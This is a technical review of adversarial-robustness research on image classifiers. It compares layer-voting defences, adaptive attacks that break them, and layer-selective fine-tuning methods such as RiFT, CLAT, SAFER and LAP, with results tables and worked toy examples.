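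Averaging the scores would let an attacker win by making one layer extremely confident. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores. For each class it takes the third-highest result across the layers, and the class with the largest value wins. Here is an invented case with two classes, in which an attack has fooled only the last layer:

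| Layer | Frog score | Truck score | Frog, after subtraction | Truck, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | −12 | 0 |

The average scores are 2 for frog and 4 for truck, so averaging gives the wrong class, "truck". The third-highest values after subtraction are 0 for frog and −1 for truck, so CrossMax outputs "frog".

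Combining the layers' votes without the multi-resolution input gave only limited robustness. On an ordinary ResNet-152, averaging the layers' scores gave no robust accuracy at perturbation budgets above about 3/255. CrossMax kept some at 5/255, still well below the standard budget of 8/255.

The reported results were much better with the multi-resolution input. Without adversarial training, the network alone had 41.44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. Taking a vote across its layers raised this to 53.12%, and combining three such networks raised it to 71.88%. The corresponding figures on CIFAR-100 were 25.00%, 46.29% and 48.16%. The best network on RobustBench at the time had 42.67% on CIFAR-100. With adversarial training, the three combined networks reached 78.13% on CIFAR-10 and 51.28% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 figures came from only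 128 test images.

Another reason for Fort and Lakshminarayanan's optimism was that attacks on their network produced changes people could recognise, such as features of the target class. They hypothesised that a network with this property would also be robust.

### What an adaptive attack left standing

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking in the defence. The random changes to the input made the loss so spiky that PGD had little chance of using its gradient to find a misclassification, and CrossMax obscured the gradient further. They also ran the original evaluation on a modified network in which every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and it found one only 60% of the time.

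Their main trick was to leave CrossMax out while searching for the perturbation. They attacked a copy of the network that averaged the layers' scores instead, then tested the resulting images on the real defence. They averaged each gradient over many random draws to deal with the randomness. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images at a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
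| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD, aimed at the averaged scores | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| PGD, also averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| PGD, also with further tuning and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a similar one based on Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The first version of this evaluation, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), reported even lower accuracies, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, but Fort found a bug that made these figures wrong. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's perturbation budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the clean image, so the total perturbation could be several times too large. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images and checked them with a separate program.

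They trained single networks with the released code because the larger and adversarially trained versions weren't public, so this attack hasn't been tried on the networks that scored 71.88% and 78.13%. But AutoAttack overestimated the simpler network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 51 points, which removes the main reason for trusting those scores.

It also changes how layer de-correlation should be interpreted. Because CrossMax uses the third-highest value for each class, changing a single layer's prediction usually isn't enough to change its answer. The adaptive attack still succeeded on most images with one small perturbation. The layers had seemed to fail independently because earlier attacks targeted them one at a time. Proposals to detect attacks by looking for disagreement between early and late probes have the same problem, since an attacker who knows about the detector can try to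 make the probes agree.

The recognisable perturbations didn't guarantee robustness either. Zhang and colleagues note that many robust networks have this property, but ME-Net, an earlier defence that also did poorly under adaptive attacks, had it too.

### Classifying by feature path

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, use the intermediate layers more simply. For each class, they average the training images' activations after every residual block and scale each average to length 1. The sequence of these class centres is the class's feature path. They compare a new image's path with the class's path at each block using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

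The method treats an image as adversarial if its path is not similar enough to any class. It then replaces the network's output with a vote among blocks 2, 3 and 4, in which each block's vote goes to the class with the most similar centre. For all other images, it keeps the network's output.

| Network and method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, ordinary training | 92.03% | 4.91% |
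| ResNet-20, feature paths | 82.77% | 44.17% |
| ResNet-20, adversarial training | 77.64% | 52.94% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 92.24% | 4.90% |
| ResNet-18, feature paths | 80.01% | 46.10% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 78.48% | 50.74% |

For the feature-path figures, Sun and colleagues used 20 steps of Auto-PGD to raise the loss of the ordinary network, then gave the resulting images to the feature-path method. This attack was not adaptive, because it used no information about the class centres, the detector or the vote. Adversarial training was tested with an attack on the output it uses, so the comparison between the two methods is unfair.

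An adaptive attack would be easy to build. Cosine similarity has a usable gradient, so an attacker could push an image's activations towards the centres of a wrong class at all the relevant blocks. This could both raise the image's similarity score above the detection threshold and mislead the vote. An attacker could also look for images that the network misclassifies but the detector accepts, so that the vote never takes place.

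Sun and colleagues set the detection threshold by separating clean images from adversarial ones and chose the blocks by their accuracy on adversarial images, although they write that their method uses no prior information about attacks. They made the adversarial images from the test set and describe no separate set for these choices, so the reported accuracies may be too high even for the attack they used.

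How deep the correct class appears to survive depends on the network and the method used to read its layers. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ResNet-152, linear probes remained accurate until the last few layers. In the nine-block ResNet-20, comparison with class centres worked best at blocks 2 to 4, and Sun and colleagues had to discard the later blocks because perturbed images had already moved towards the wrong class.

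## Fine-tuning only the critical layers

Unlike voting among layers, layer-selective fine-tuning changes a few of the network's weights. It freezes most layers of a network, usually one that has been through adversarial training, and continues to train the rest. The aim is to repair two side effects of adversarial training: lower clean accuracy and a form of overfitting.

### Robust overfitting

A network overfits when it keeps improving on its training data but gets worse on new data. Ordinary image classifiers overfit little, so engineers usually train them for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training leads to more overfitting. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked test images peaked shortly after the first reduction in the size of the weight updates, at epoch 100. It then fell for the rest of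 training, although the loss on attacked training images kept improving. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Best accuracy under PGD | Accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

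The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the weights from the best point in training. With it, plain adversarial training reached 56.8% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the 56.6% reported for TRADES, which had looked like a substantial improvement. Rice and colleagues also tried standard remedies such as weight penalties and data augmentation. None did better than early stopping, except that adding unlabelled images sometimes helped. Because the last checkpoint of ordinary adversarial training is easy to beat, a new method has to be better than the best checkpoint.

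### Why training fewer layers might help

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to excessive memorisation of the training labels. If that is right, freezing most of the weights should reduce how much the network can memorise. But Rice and colleagues found that changing the size of the network didn't prevent robust overfitting, so training fewer weights may not be enough, and it may matter which weights are trained.

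Ramkumar, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization*, attribute overfitting to the later layers, which they argue have more capacity to memorise. They argue that early layers learn more general features and, as the retraining experiments suggested, contribute more to robustness. Their method, FOMO, periodically resets a random subset of the weights in the last two layers and then resumes adversarial training. With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, an 18-layer ResNet's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 52.32% at its best to 44.44% at the end. With FOMO, it fell only from 56.68% to 56.46%.

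FOMO also keeps a running average of the network's weights and trains the network to agree with this averaged copy. An older method that combined weight averaging with distillation (training on another network's outputs) had almost as small a decline, from 54.59% to 54.42%, without resetting any layers. So FOMO's results don't show that the later layers were the cause.

### RiFT trains the least critical layer

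Robust Critical Fine-Tuning, or RiFT, measures how much a network's robustness depends on each layer's weights. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, define a layer's module robust criticality as

$$\mathrm{MRC}_i = \max_{\|\Delta\theta_i\|_2 \,\leq\, 0.1\,\|\theta_i\|_2} R(\theta + \Delta\theta_i) - R(\theta)$$

Here $R$ is the network's average loss under attack, and $\Delta\theta_i$ changes only the weights of layer $i$. The score is the largest rise in this loss that a change of at most 10% to the layer's weights can cause. Unlike the spectral norm, the score doesn't depend on how a layer's weights are scaled, because the limit is a percentage.

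Finding the exact maximum would require a new attack on the images after every change to the weights. Zhu and colleagues instead attack the images once, keep the attacked images fixed, and take ten gradient steps on the layer's weights to increase the loss.

The scores varied widely within an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The worst change found for a convolutional layer in the second of the network's four groups of blocks raised the loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 percentage points. The worst change found for a layer near the end of the network raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53.03 points, almost to zero.

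RiFT then has three steps:

1. Select the layer with the lowest score and freeze all the others.
2. Train this layer on clean images for ten epochs.
3. Mix the original weights $\theta_{\mathrm{AT}}$ with the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\mathrm{FT}}$, using

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{AT}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{FT}}$$

The experimenter tries values of $\alpha$ in steps of 0.05 and keeps the one with the highest clean accuracy, provided that robust accuracy falls by no more than 0.1 points. The best value was usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

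Zhu and colleagues prove that clean training can't raise the adversarial loss by more than $\mathrm{MRC}_i$ if the weights stay within the 10% limit. This follows directly from the definition of $\mathrm{MRC}_i$ as the maximum increase over all such changes. In practice, RiFT doesn't enforce the limit, and ten gradient steps may miss the true maximum, so RiFT relies on the mixing step to protect robustness.

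| Network and data | Clean, before | Clean, after | Under PGD, before | Under PGD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.46% | 83.44% | 53.63% | 53.65% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.41% | 87.89% | 55.40% | 55.41% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 57.10% | 58.74% | 30.15% | 30.17% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 62.35% | 64.56% | 31.66% | 31.64% |
| WideResNet-34-10, Tiny ImageNet | 52.78% | 55.31% | 26.07% | 26.17% |

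Clean accuracy rose by 0.5 to 2.5 points, and accuracy on images with natural corruptions rose by a similar amount. Robust accuracy hardly changed, which is the aim of the selection rule in step 3. Zhu and colleagues chose the checkpoints by their accuracy on the test set and tested robustness only with ten-step PGD, so AutoAttack might reveal a small loss in robust accuracy.

The choice of layer made little difference to clean accuracy. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the least critical layer gave 83.44%, the most critical 83.36%, the last layer 83.35%, and all layers 83.56%. Robust accuracy was 53.65% for the least critical layer and between 52.48% and 52.75% for the others. This comparison seems uneven, because Zhu and colleagues can't have applied the rule in step 3 to the other three versions, which lost about a point of robust accuracy. The rule can always avoid a loss of more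 than 0.1 points, since setting $\alpha$ to zero returns the original network, whose robust accuracy is 53.63%. Their plots of the whole mixing path do favour the least critical layer on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 fine-tuning a highly critical layer could also improve both clean and robust accuracy.

### CLAT trains the most critical layers

Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, do almost the reverse. CLAT stands for Criticality-Leveraged Adversarial Training, and its score concerns features instead of weights. They first define the weakness of layer $i$'s features, then divide it by the weakness of the previous layer's:

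$$W_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon}\|h_i(x+\delta) - h_i(x)\|_2\Big], \qquad C_i = \frac{W_i}{W_{i-1}}$$

$N_i$ is the number of features at layer $i$, so the criticality $C_i$ is a version of the layer's amplification. Finding the worst perturbation separately for each layer would be slow, so CLAT runs one PGD attack on the network's output and uses the same perturbed images for every layer. It then computes all the scores from one forward pass with clean images and one with perturbed images. Ten images were enough for a nearly stable ranking, and AutoAttack images gave the same top five layers as PGD images in all three networks tested.

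The score doesn't divide the displacement by the size of the clean activations, so rescaling a layer's weights can change its rank. Dividing by $N_i$ also gives higher scores to layers that reduce the number of features. Suppose a layer has a quarter as many outputs as inputs, and each output moves as far as each input did. The $\ell_2$ displacement halves, but $N_i$ falls to a quarter, so the score is 2. The first layer has no predecessor, so Gopal and colleagues set $C_1 = W_1$, which isn't comparable with the other layers' ratios.

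CLAT starts after a period of ordinary adversarial training, usually 50 epochs. It selects about 5% of the layers, those with the highest scores, and freezes the rest. This means three layers in a ResNet-50 and one in a ResNet-18. It then trains the selected layers, the set $S$, to lower

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon}\, \sum_{i \in S} \|h_i(x+\delta) - h_i(x)\|_2$$

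The first term is the classification loss on clean images. Perturbed images enter only through the second term, which pulls their features towards those of the clean images. Every ten epochs, CLAT recalculates the scores and reselects the layers. In ResNet-50, it selected layers 34, 41 and 48 at epoch 70, layers 48, 3 and 36 at epoch 80, and layers 36, 2 and 40 at epoch 90.

| Network and data | Clean | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
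|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 81.38% → 83.78% | 56.35% → 59.54% | 46.22% → 49.45% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 80.05% → 81.03% | 58.15% → 60.60% | 47.56% → 49.91% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.41% → 88.97% | 55.40% → 57.11% | 51.50% → 52.88% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.46% → 83.89% | 53.63% → 55.37% | 40.48% → 42.86% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 58.16% → 61.88% | 33.01% → 36.23% | 23.48% → 25.81% |
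| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 65.88% → 67.12% | 33.18% → 36.91% | not reported |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 63.25% → 66.10% | 32.56% → 35.48% | not reported |
| WideResNet-34-10, ImageNet | 64.31% → 66.12% | 31.08% → 33.59% | not reported |

On CIFAR-10, the gains under AutoAttack were about as large as those under PGD, so they probably don't come from gradient masking. (Some of the paper's tables label the PGD figures as 20-step results and others as 10-step results.) Gopal and colleagues say they ran each experiment at least ten times and reported the lowest robust accuracy.

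The baselines are less convincing. CLAT's ResNet-50 only roughly matched the robust accuracy of a RobustBench ResNet-50 trained with ordinary adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was lower. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a weak starting point.

Gopal and colleagues appear to have copied the ResNet-18 baseline's clean accuracy and its accuracy under PGD from Zhu and colleagues, because the figures match to the second decimal place on both CIFAR datasets. Zhu and colleagues attacked with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.0314, while CLAT's tests used 0.03. If accuracy falls evenly as the budget grows, the smaller budget alone would account for about 1.2 points of the 1.74-point gain reported for CLAT on this network under PGD.

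The comparison with RiFT also contains an error. For WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100, Gopal and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 62.35% for RiFT, just below CLAT's 62.38%. But 62.35% was the model's accuracy before RiFT, which raised it to 64.56%.

Fine-tuning 3% of the weights saved no time. An epoch of CLAT on DenseNet-121 took 69 seconds, against 67 for ordinary adversarial training, because generating attacks takes most of the time. Limiting the trainable weights with LoRA, which trains small corrections to frozen weight matrices, did not work as well as CLAT. With LoRA, ResNet-18 had almost the same robust accuracy under PGD (55.38%), but a clean accuracy of only 76.57%.

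### Random layers, least critical layers and fixed layers

Gopal and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with other layers to show that the score picks the right ones. They report these tests in separate tables, and the results are more puzzling when compared side by side.

| Layers that CLAT fine-tuned | ResNet-50, PGD | ResNet-50, AutoAttack | DenseNet-121, PGD | DenseNet-121, AutoAttack |
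|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most critical, reselected | 59.54% | 49.45% | 60.60% | 49.91% |
| Least critical | 57.01% | 47.10% | 59.25% | 48.81% |
| None (adversarial training only) | 56.35% | 46.22% | 58.15% | 47.56% |
| Most critical, never reselected | 54.22% | 46.08% | 57.01% | 47.12% |
| Random, reselected | 51.44% | 40.29% | 51.35% | 39.81% |

Fine-tuning random layers worked far worse than fine-tuning either the most or the least critical layers, and even worse than no fine-tuning. If a high score made a layer a good choice, random layers should have fallen between the two. One possible reason for the poor result is that Gopal and colleagues chose the best number of layers for the least critical test but describe no such tuning for the random one. The random-layer comparison also contains at least one copying error, since its CIFAR-100 results for CLAT on ResNet-18 are identical to those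 given elsewhere for VGG-19.

The least critical layers are therefore a better control. Choosing the most critical layers instead gave 2.5 points more accuracy under PGD in ResNet-50 and 1.4 more in DenseNet-121, much less than the 8 or 9 points the random-layer test implies. This is still evidence that the score helps. But fine-tuning the most critical layers without reselecting them lowered robust accuracy, while fine-tuning the least critical ones raised it, so reselection mattered at least as much as the ranking.

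### SAFER and vision transformers

The same research group then turned to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention layers to combine information across them. Gopal, Yang and colleagues, in *SAFER* (2025), argue that feature scores like CLAT's work badly here, because a transformer's attention, projection and other layers produce outputs that can't easily be compared. SAFER therefore scores the weights:

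$$\gamma_i = \sum_x \Big[\max_{\|\nu\|_2 \leq \rho} L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_i + \nu, x) - L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_i, x)\Big] \approx \rho \sum_x \left\|\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{adv}}}{\partial \theta_i}\right\|_2$$

$L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the loss on attacked images, and $\gamma_i$ is its sharpness, or how steeply it can rise when layer $i$'s weights move by a small distance $\rho$. The approximation on the right replaces the search for the most harmful weight change with the length of the loss gradient, which backpropagation already computes. The idea comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method based on a theorem that bounds the gap between training and test loss by the sharpness of the loss around the network's weights. Gopal and colleagues infer that the sharpest layers are the most prone to overfitting.

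SAFER selects the highest-scoring layers, about 5% of the total, and repeats the selection every ten epochs. It trains them with SAM on attacked images. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. An epoch took 298 seconds on the small transformer DeiT-Tiny, about 3% longer than ordinary adversarial training.

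On CIFAR-10, SAFER raised DeiT-Tiny's clean accuracy from 75.46% to 82.36%. The table shows robust accuracy for the three transformers on which Gopal and colleagues also tested random layers.

| Network | Attack | Adversarial training | SAM on all layers | SAFER, random layers | SAFER, sharpest layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | PGD | 48.10% | 54.45% | 65.46% | 68.50% |
| | AutoAttack | 43.62% | 45.12% | 45.38% | 50.12% |
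| ViT-S | PGD | 50.86% | 52.10% | 64.35% | 68.89% |
| | AutoAttack | 46.37% | 48.11% | 46.19% | 50.12% |
| Swin-B | PGD | 50.19% | not reported | 49.72% | 53.65% |
| | AutoAttack | 46.89% | not reported | 44.38% | 52.00% |

The paper's headline gains of up to 20% were measured with PGD. For DeiT-Tiny, the gain was 20.4 points under PGD but only 6.5 under AutoAttack. SAFER widened the gap between the two tests from 4.5 points to 18.4, so PGD missed many perturbations that could fool the fine-tuned network, and AutoAttack is a better measure of the gains. Gopal and colleagues rule out gradient masking because attacks transferred from other networks did less damage than direct ones, but this is a weak check because transferred attacks often fail for other reasons.

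The AutoAttack results also support selecting layers more strongly than the PGD results do. Under PGD, choosing layers at random gave 17.4 of the 20.4 points DeiT-Tiny gained, so most of the apparent gain didn't depend on the score used to select them. Under AutoAttack, random layers gave only 1.8 of DeiT-Tiny's 6.5 points and slightly lowered ViT-S's accuracy, while choosing the sharpest layers helped in all three networks. SAFER's advantage over applying SAM to every layer was less consistent. It was 5 points for DeiT-Tiny and 2 for ViT-S on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 ViT-S had 25.50% accuracy with SAFER and 25.52% with SAM on all layers.

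Some of the AutoAttack figures must be wrong, however. The paper reports that ConViT-S, another transformer, has 38.65% accuracy under PGD and 45.02% under AutoAttack when trained with SAM. Since AutoAttack includes stronger versions of PGD, accuracy under AutoAttack should almost never be higher than under plain PGD.

Gopal and colleagues also applied RiFT and CLAT to transformers and found that both lowered robust accuracy. These are their results for CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD.

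| Network | Adversarial training | RiFT | CLAT | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 48.10% | 44.32% | 46.29% | 68.50% |
| ViT-S | 50.86% | 45.93% | 46.12% | 68.89% |
| ResNet-18 | 53.63% | 54.65% | 55.37% | 56.98% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 57.40% | 55.01% | 57.11% | 59.02% |

RiFT's reported losses of four or five points are hard to reconcile with its method, because the last step can always return the original weights. Gopal and colleagues probably left out this step or changed the rule for choosing $\alpha$. Their text describes RiFT and CLAT as improving convolutional networks, but both are below the baseline for WideResNet-34-10. In the CLAT paper, that baseline was 55.40%, which would put CLAT ahead. The retest of CLAT isn't independent, because the two papers share most of their authors.

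### Why both ends of the ranking can be right

RiFT trains the least critical layer, while CLAT and SAFER train the most critical ones. These choices would contradict each other only if the methods used the same score to measure criticality and had the same goal.

| Method | A high score means | Layers trained | Training | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiFT | Small relative weight changes destroy robustness | One, with the lowest score | Clean images | Higher clean accuracy at the same robustness |
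| CLAT | The layer enlarges the perturbation | About 5%, with the highest scores | Clean images, plus a penalty on displacement | Features that move less under attack |
| SAFER | The adversarial loss is steep in the layer's weights | About 5%, with the highest scores | Attacked images, with SAM | Less overfitting |

Gopal and colleagues compare fine-tuning layers with low CLAT scores to RiFT, but a layer can have a low CLAT score and a high RiFT score. Take an invented layer that receives two features, $a = 10 + s/2$ and $b = 10 - s/2$, where $s$ is 1 or −1 depending on the class. It computes

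$$0.1a - 0.1b = 0.1s$$

and the network predicts the class from the sign. The layer shrinks any displacement to at most about a seventh of its size, so it amplifies nothing. But changing its weights by 10%, to 0.11 and −0.09, adds 0.2 to the output, which turns −0.1 into 0.1 and gives the wrong class. Robustness depends heavily on these weights even though the layer handles perturbations well.

RiFT and SAFER are more alike, since both measure how far the adversarial loss can rise when a layer's weights change. RiFT trains on clean images, which does not protect robustness, so it picks the layer where the loss rises least. SAFER trains on attacked images to flatten the loss, so it picks the layer where the loss rises most.

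Even the RiFT and SAFER scores can rank layers differently, because RiFT limits the change as a percentage of the weights and SAFER limits it in absolute terms. Suppose one layer has weights of length 10 and a gradient of length 0.5, and another has weights of length 2 and a gradient of length 1. SAFER scores the second layer higher because its gradient is larger. A 10% change moves the first layer's weights by 1 and the second's by 0.2, which raises the loss by about 0.5 and 0.2, so RiFT scores the first layer higher.

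### Layer-aware weight perturbation

Another method, from *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024), uses differences between layers throughout training, without freezing any of them. It addresses catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse seen in single-step adversarial training. This is a separate failure from robust overfitting, which is gradual and also affects networks trained with PGD.

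They followed an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 through such a collapse, at a budget of 16/255, and randomly changed the weights of one layer at a time. Before the collapse, the loss was less sensitive to changes in the early layers than in the late ones. The early layers changed first, and by the end they were the most sensitive and their largest singular values had almost tripled.

Lin, Yu and colleagues believe that the collapsed network relies on a few large weights in the early layers, which block single-step attacks but not stronger ones. To test this, they removed the largest 10% of the weights in layers 1 to 5. Accuracy under the single-step attack fell by 22 points, while accuracy under PGD rose to 2.65%. Removing large weights from layers 14 to 17 had less effect. These results fit their explanation, but removing 10% of the weights recovered very little of the lost robustness, and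 removing more recovered only part of it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) restates their conclusion in almost the same words, so it doesn't count as separate support.

Their defence, Layer-Aware Adversarial Weight Perturbation (LAP), pushes each layer's weights in the direction that raises the loss, so that the network can't settle into relying on a few of them. The size of the push, relative to the weights, is

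$$\lambda_l = \beta\left(1 - \left(\frac{\ln l}{\ln(L+1)}\right)^{0.3}\right)$$

for layer $l$ of $L$. In an 18-layer network, the first layer gets the full $\beta$, the second about 35% of it, the ninth about 8% and the last less than 1%. The same backward pass supplies the gradients for the images and the weights, so training takes only about 7% longer.

LAP can be added to any single-step method. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for two such methods, with ten-step PGD training for comparison. One method starts each attack from a random point within the perturbation budget, and the other starts from stronger noise.

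| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 42.88% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Random start, with LAP | 43.14% | 15.69% | 8.04% |
| Stronger noise | 44.21% | 18.58% | 0.00% |
| Stronger noise, with LAP | 44.97% | 19.55% | 8.85% |
| PGD, ten steps | 46.37% | 21.98% | 10.88% |

LAP restored most of the robustness that PGD training achieves when the original method had collapsed, and took about a fifth of the time. It added less than one point when the original method had not collapsed, which was the case for both methods at the standard budget of 8/255.

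Lin, Yu and colleagues also tested whether the emphasis on early layers was necessary. Perturbing only the first layer didn't prevent the collapse. Perturbing all layers without this emphasis did, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 was 12.53%. However, clean accuracy was 30.00%, compared with 64.83% for LAP. The emphasis on early layers mainly helped preserve clean accuracy, and the later layers still needed some perturbation to prevent the collapse.

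## Why studies name different layers, and whether sensitivity justifies a defence

Studies of layer sensitivity have named different layers, some early, some middle and some late. The first five rows of this table all concern 18-layer ResNets trained on the same images.

| Study | What it measured | Network and data | Layers it named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siddiqui and Breuel | Robust accuracy after retraining part of the network | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | About the first seven |
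| Ben Hmida and colleagues | Accuracy after repairing abnormal activations | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Middle blocks |
| Zhu and colleagues | Rise in loss after the worst 10% change to a layer's weights | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | One near the end |
| Gopal and colleagues (CLAT) | Displacement leaving a layer, divided by displacement reaching it | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11, then 10, 4, 2 and 12 |
| Lin, Yu and colleagues | Rise in loss after random weight changes | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, after catastrophic overfitting | Early |
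| Siddiqui and Breuel | Robust accuracy after retraining part of the network | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Early and middle |
| Khalooei and colleagues | Relative displacement | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 0 or 1 |
| Bakiskan and colleagues | Loss under attack after retraining part of the network | A ResNet and a VGG, CIFAR-10 | Early |
| Kumari and colleagues | Accuracy when the attack starts at a hidden layer | Adversarially trained ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Deep, except the last few |
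| Fort and Lakshminarayanan | Depth at which probes lose the correct class | ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | The last few |
| Gopal and colleagues (SAFER) | Steepness of the adversarial loss in a layer's weights | DeiT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 11 and 10 |

The ResNet-18 studies disagree mostly because they measured different things, as the second column shows. The architecture and dataset can't explain the disagreement, but the stage of training also matters. Zhu and colleagues and Lin, Yu and colleagues both changed one layer's weights at a time and recorded the rise in loss, but the first group named a late layer and the second named early ones. Lin, Yu and colleagues were studying a network during a training collapse. Before the collapse, they too had found the late layers more sensitive, so the two results roughly agree when compared at the same stage.

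### A layer that amplifies without doing much harm

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* bases its layer score on the idea that layers with larger spectral norms are more sensitive to input perturbations. A small network with no ReLUs shows why such a layer may be a poor place to defend. It takes two numbers and multiplies them by two matrices in turn:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

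It then adds the two results, and the sign of the sum gives the class. Layer 1 turns an input $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1, 4x_2)$, and layer 2 turns that into $(x_1, 0.4x_2)$, so the output is

$$f(x) = x_1 + 0.4\,x_2$$

For the input $(1, 0)$ the output is 1, which is positive. To change the class, an attacker has to bring the output down to 0. The shortest way is to move against the gradient $(1, 0.4)$, and the distance is

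$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 0.4^2}} \approx 0.93$$

Layer 1 has a gain of 4 and layer 2 has a gain of 1, so a defender looking for amplification would choose layer 1. If the defender replaces $W_1$ with the identity matrix, layer 1's gain falls to 1, the output becomes $x_1 + 0.1x_2$, and the distance to the boundary becomes $1/\sqrt{1.01} \approx 0.995$. Cutting the gain by three-quarters makes the network only about 7% harder to fool, because layer 2 was already suppressing the direction that layer 1 stretched.

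Replacing layer 2 with the identity instead gives $x_1 + 4x_2$, and the distance falls to 0.24. The network's robustness depends far more on layer 2, even though that layer does not amplify perturbations.

The same network shows how an attack on hidden features can overstate the danger. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.2, the best attack on the input works like this:

1. It moves the input by 0.2 against the gradient, which is a change of about $(-0.186, -0.074)$.
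2. The output falls by $0.186 + 0.4 \times 0.074 \approx 0.215$.
3. The features after layer 1 move by $(-0.186, -0.297)$, a distance of 0.350.

The rest of the network computes $h_1 + 0.1h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two features. If an attacker could move those features by the same distance, 0.350, in any direction, the best attack would lower the output by $0.350 \times \sqrt{1.01} \approx 0.352$, about 60% more than any permitted input can lower it. That attack requires moving $h_1$ by 0.349, but $h_1$ equals $x_1$, which the attacker can change by at most 0.2.

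### The argument in five steps

The example shows that a high score doesn't always justify a defence, but not how often the inference fails in real networks. To get from "this layer is sensitive" to "defend this layer", a researcher needs five premises:

1. The score measures the layer itself, not its scale, its position or the attack used.
2. The ranking of layers holds across architectures, datasets and stages of training.
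3. Lowering the score raises the whole network's robust accuracy.
4. Working on that layer helps more than equal effort on other layers.
5. The gain survives an attack designed for the defence.

### Scale, position and the attack

Researchers have corrected for some of these influences. The score that Zhu and colleagues use doesn't depend on the overall scale of a layer's weights, and CLAT's ratio removes most of the effect of position.

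There is also evidence that a sensitivity score can predict what an attacker can use. Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, scored single neurons, the units that each produce one feature. They defined a neuron's sensitivity as the smallest change to its output that changes the network's prediction. For a neuron $j$ that feeds directly into the class scores, this is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{s_y - s_k}{w_{kj} - w_{yj}}$$

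where $s_y$ is the score of the predicted class, $s_k$ is the score of a rival class, and $w_{yj}$ and $w_{kj}$ are the weights from the neuron to those classes. A small $\Delta_j$ means a sensitive neuron. They then attacked the network through one neuron at a time, by searching for an image that produced the class scores the network would give if that neuron had moved by $\Delta_j$. In adversarially trained networks, attacks through more sensitive neurons succeeded more often. The pattern held for about 400 of the 512 neurons and broke down among those whose output hardly varied from image to image.

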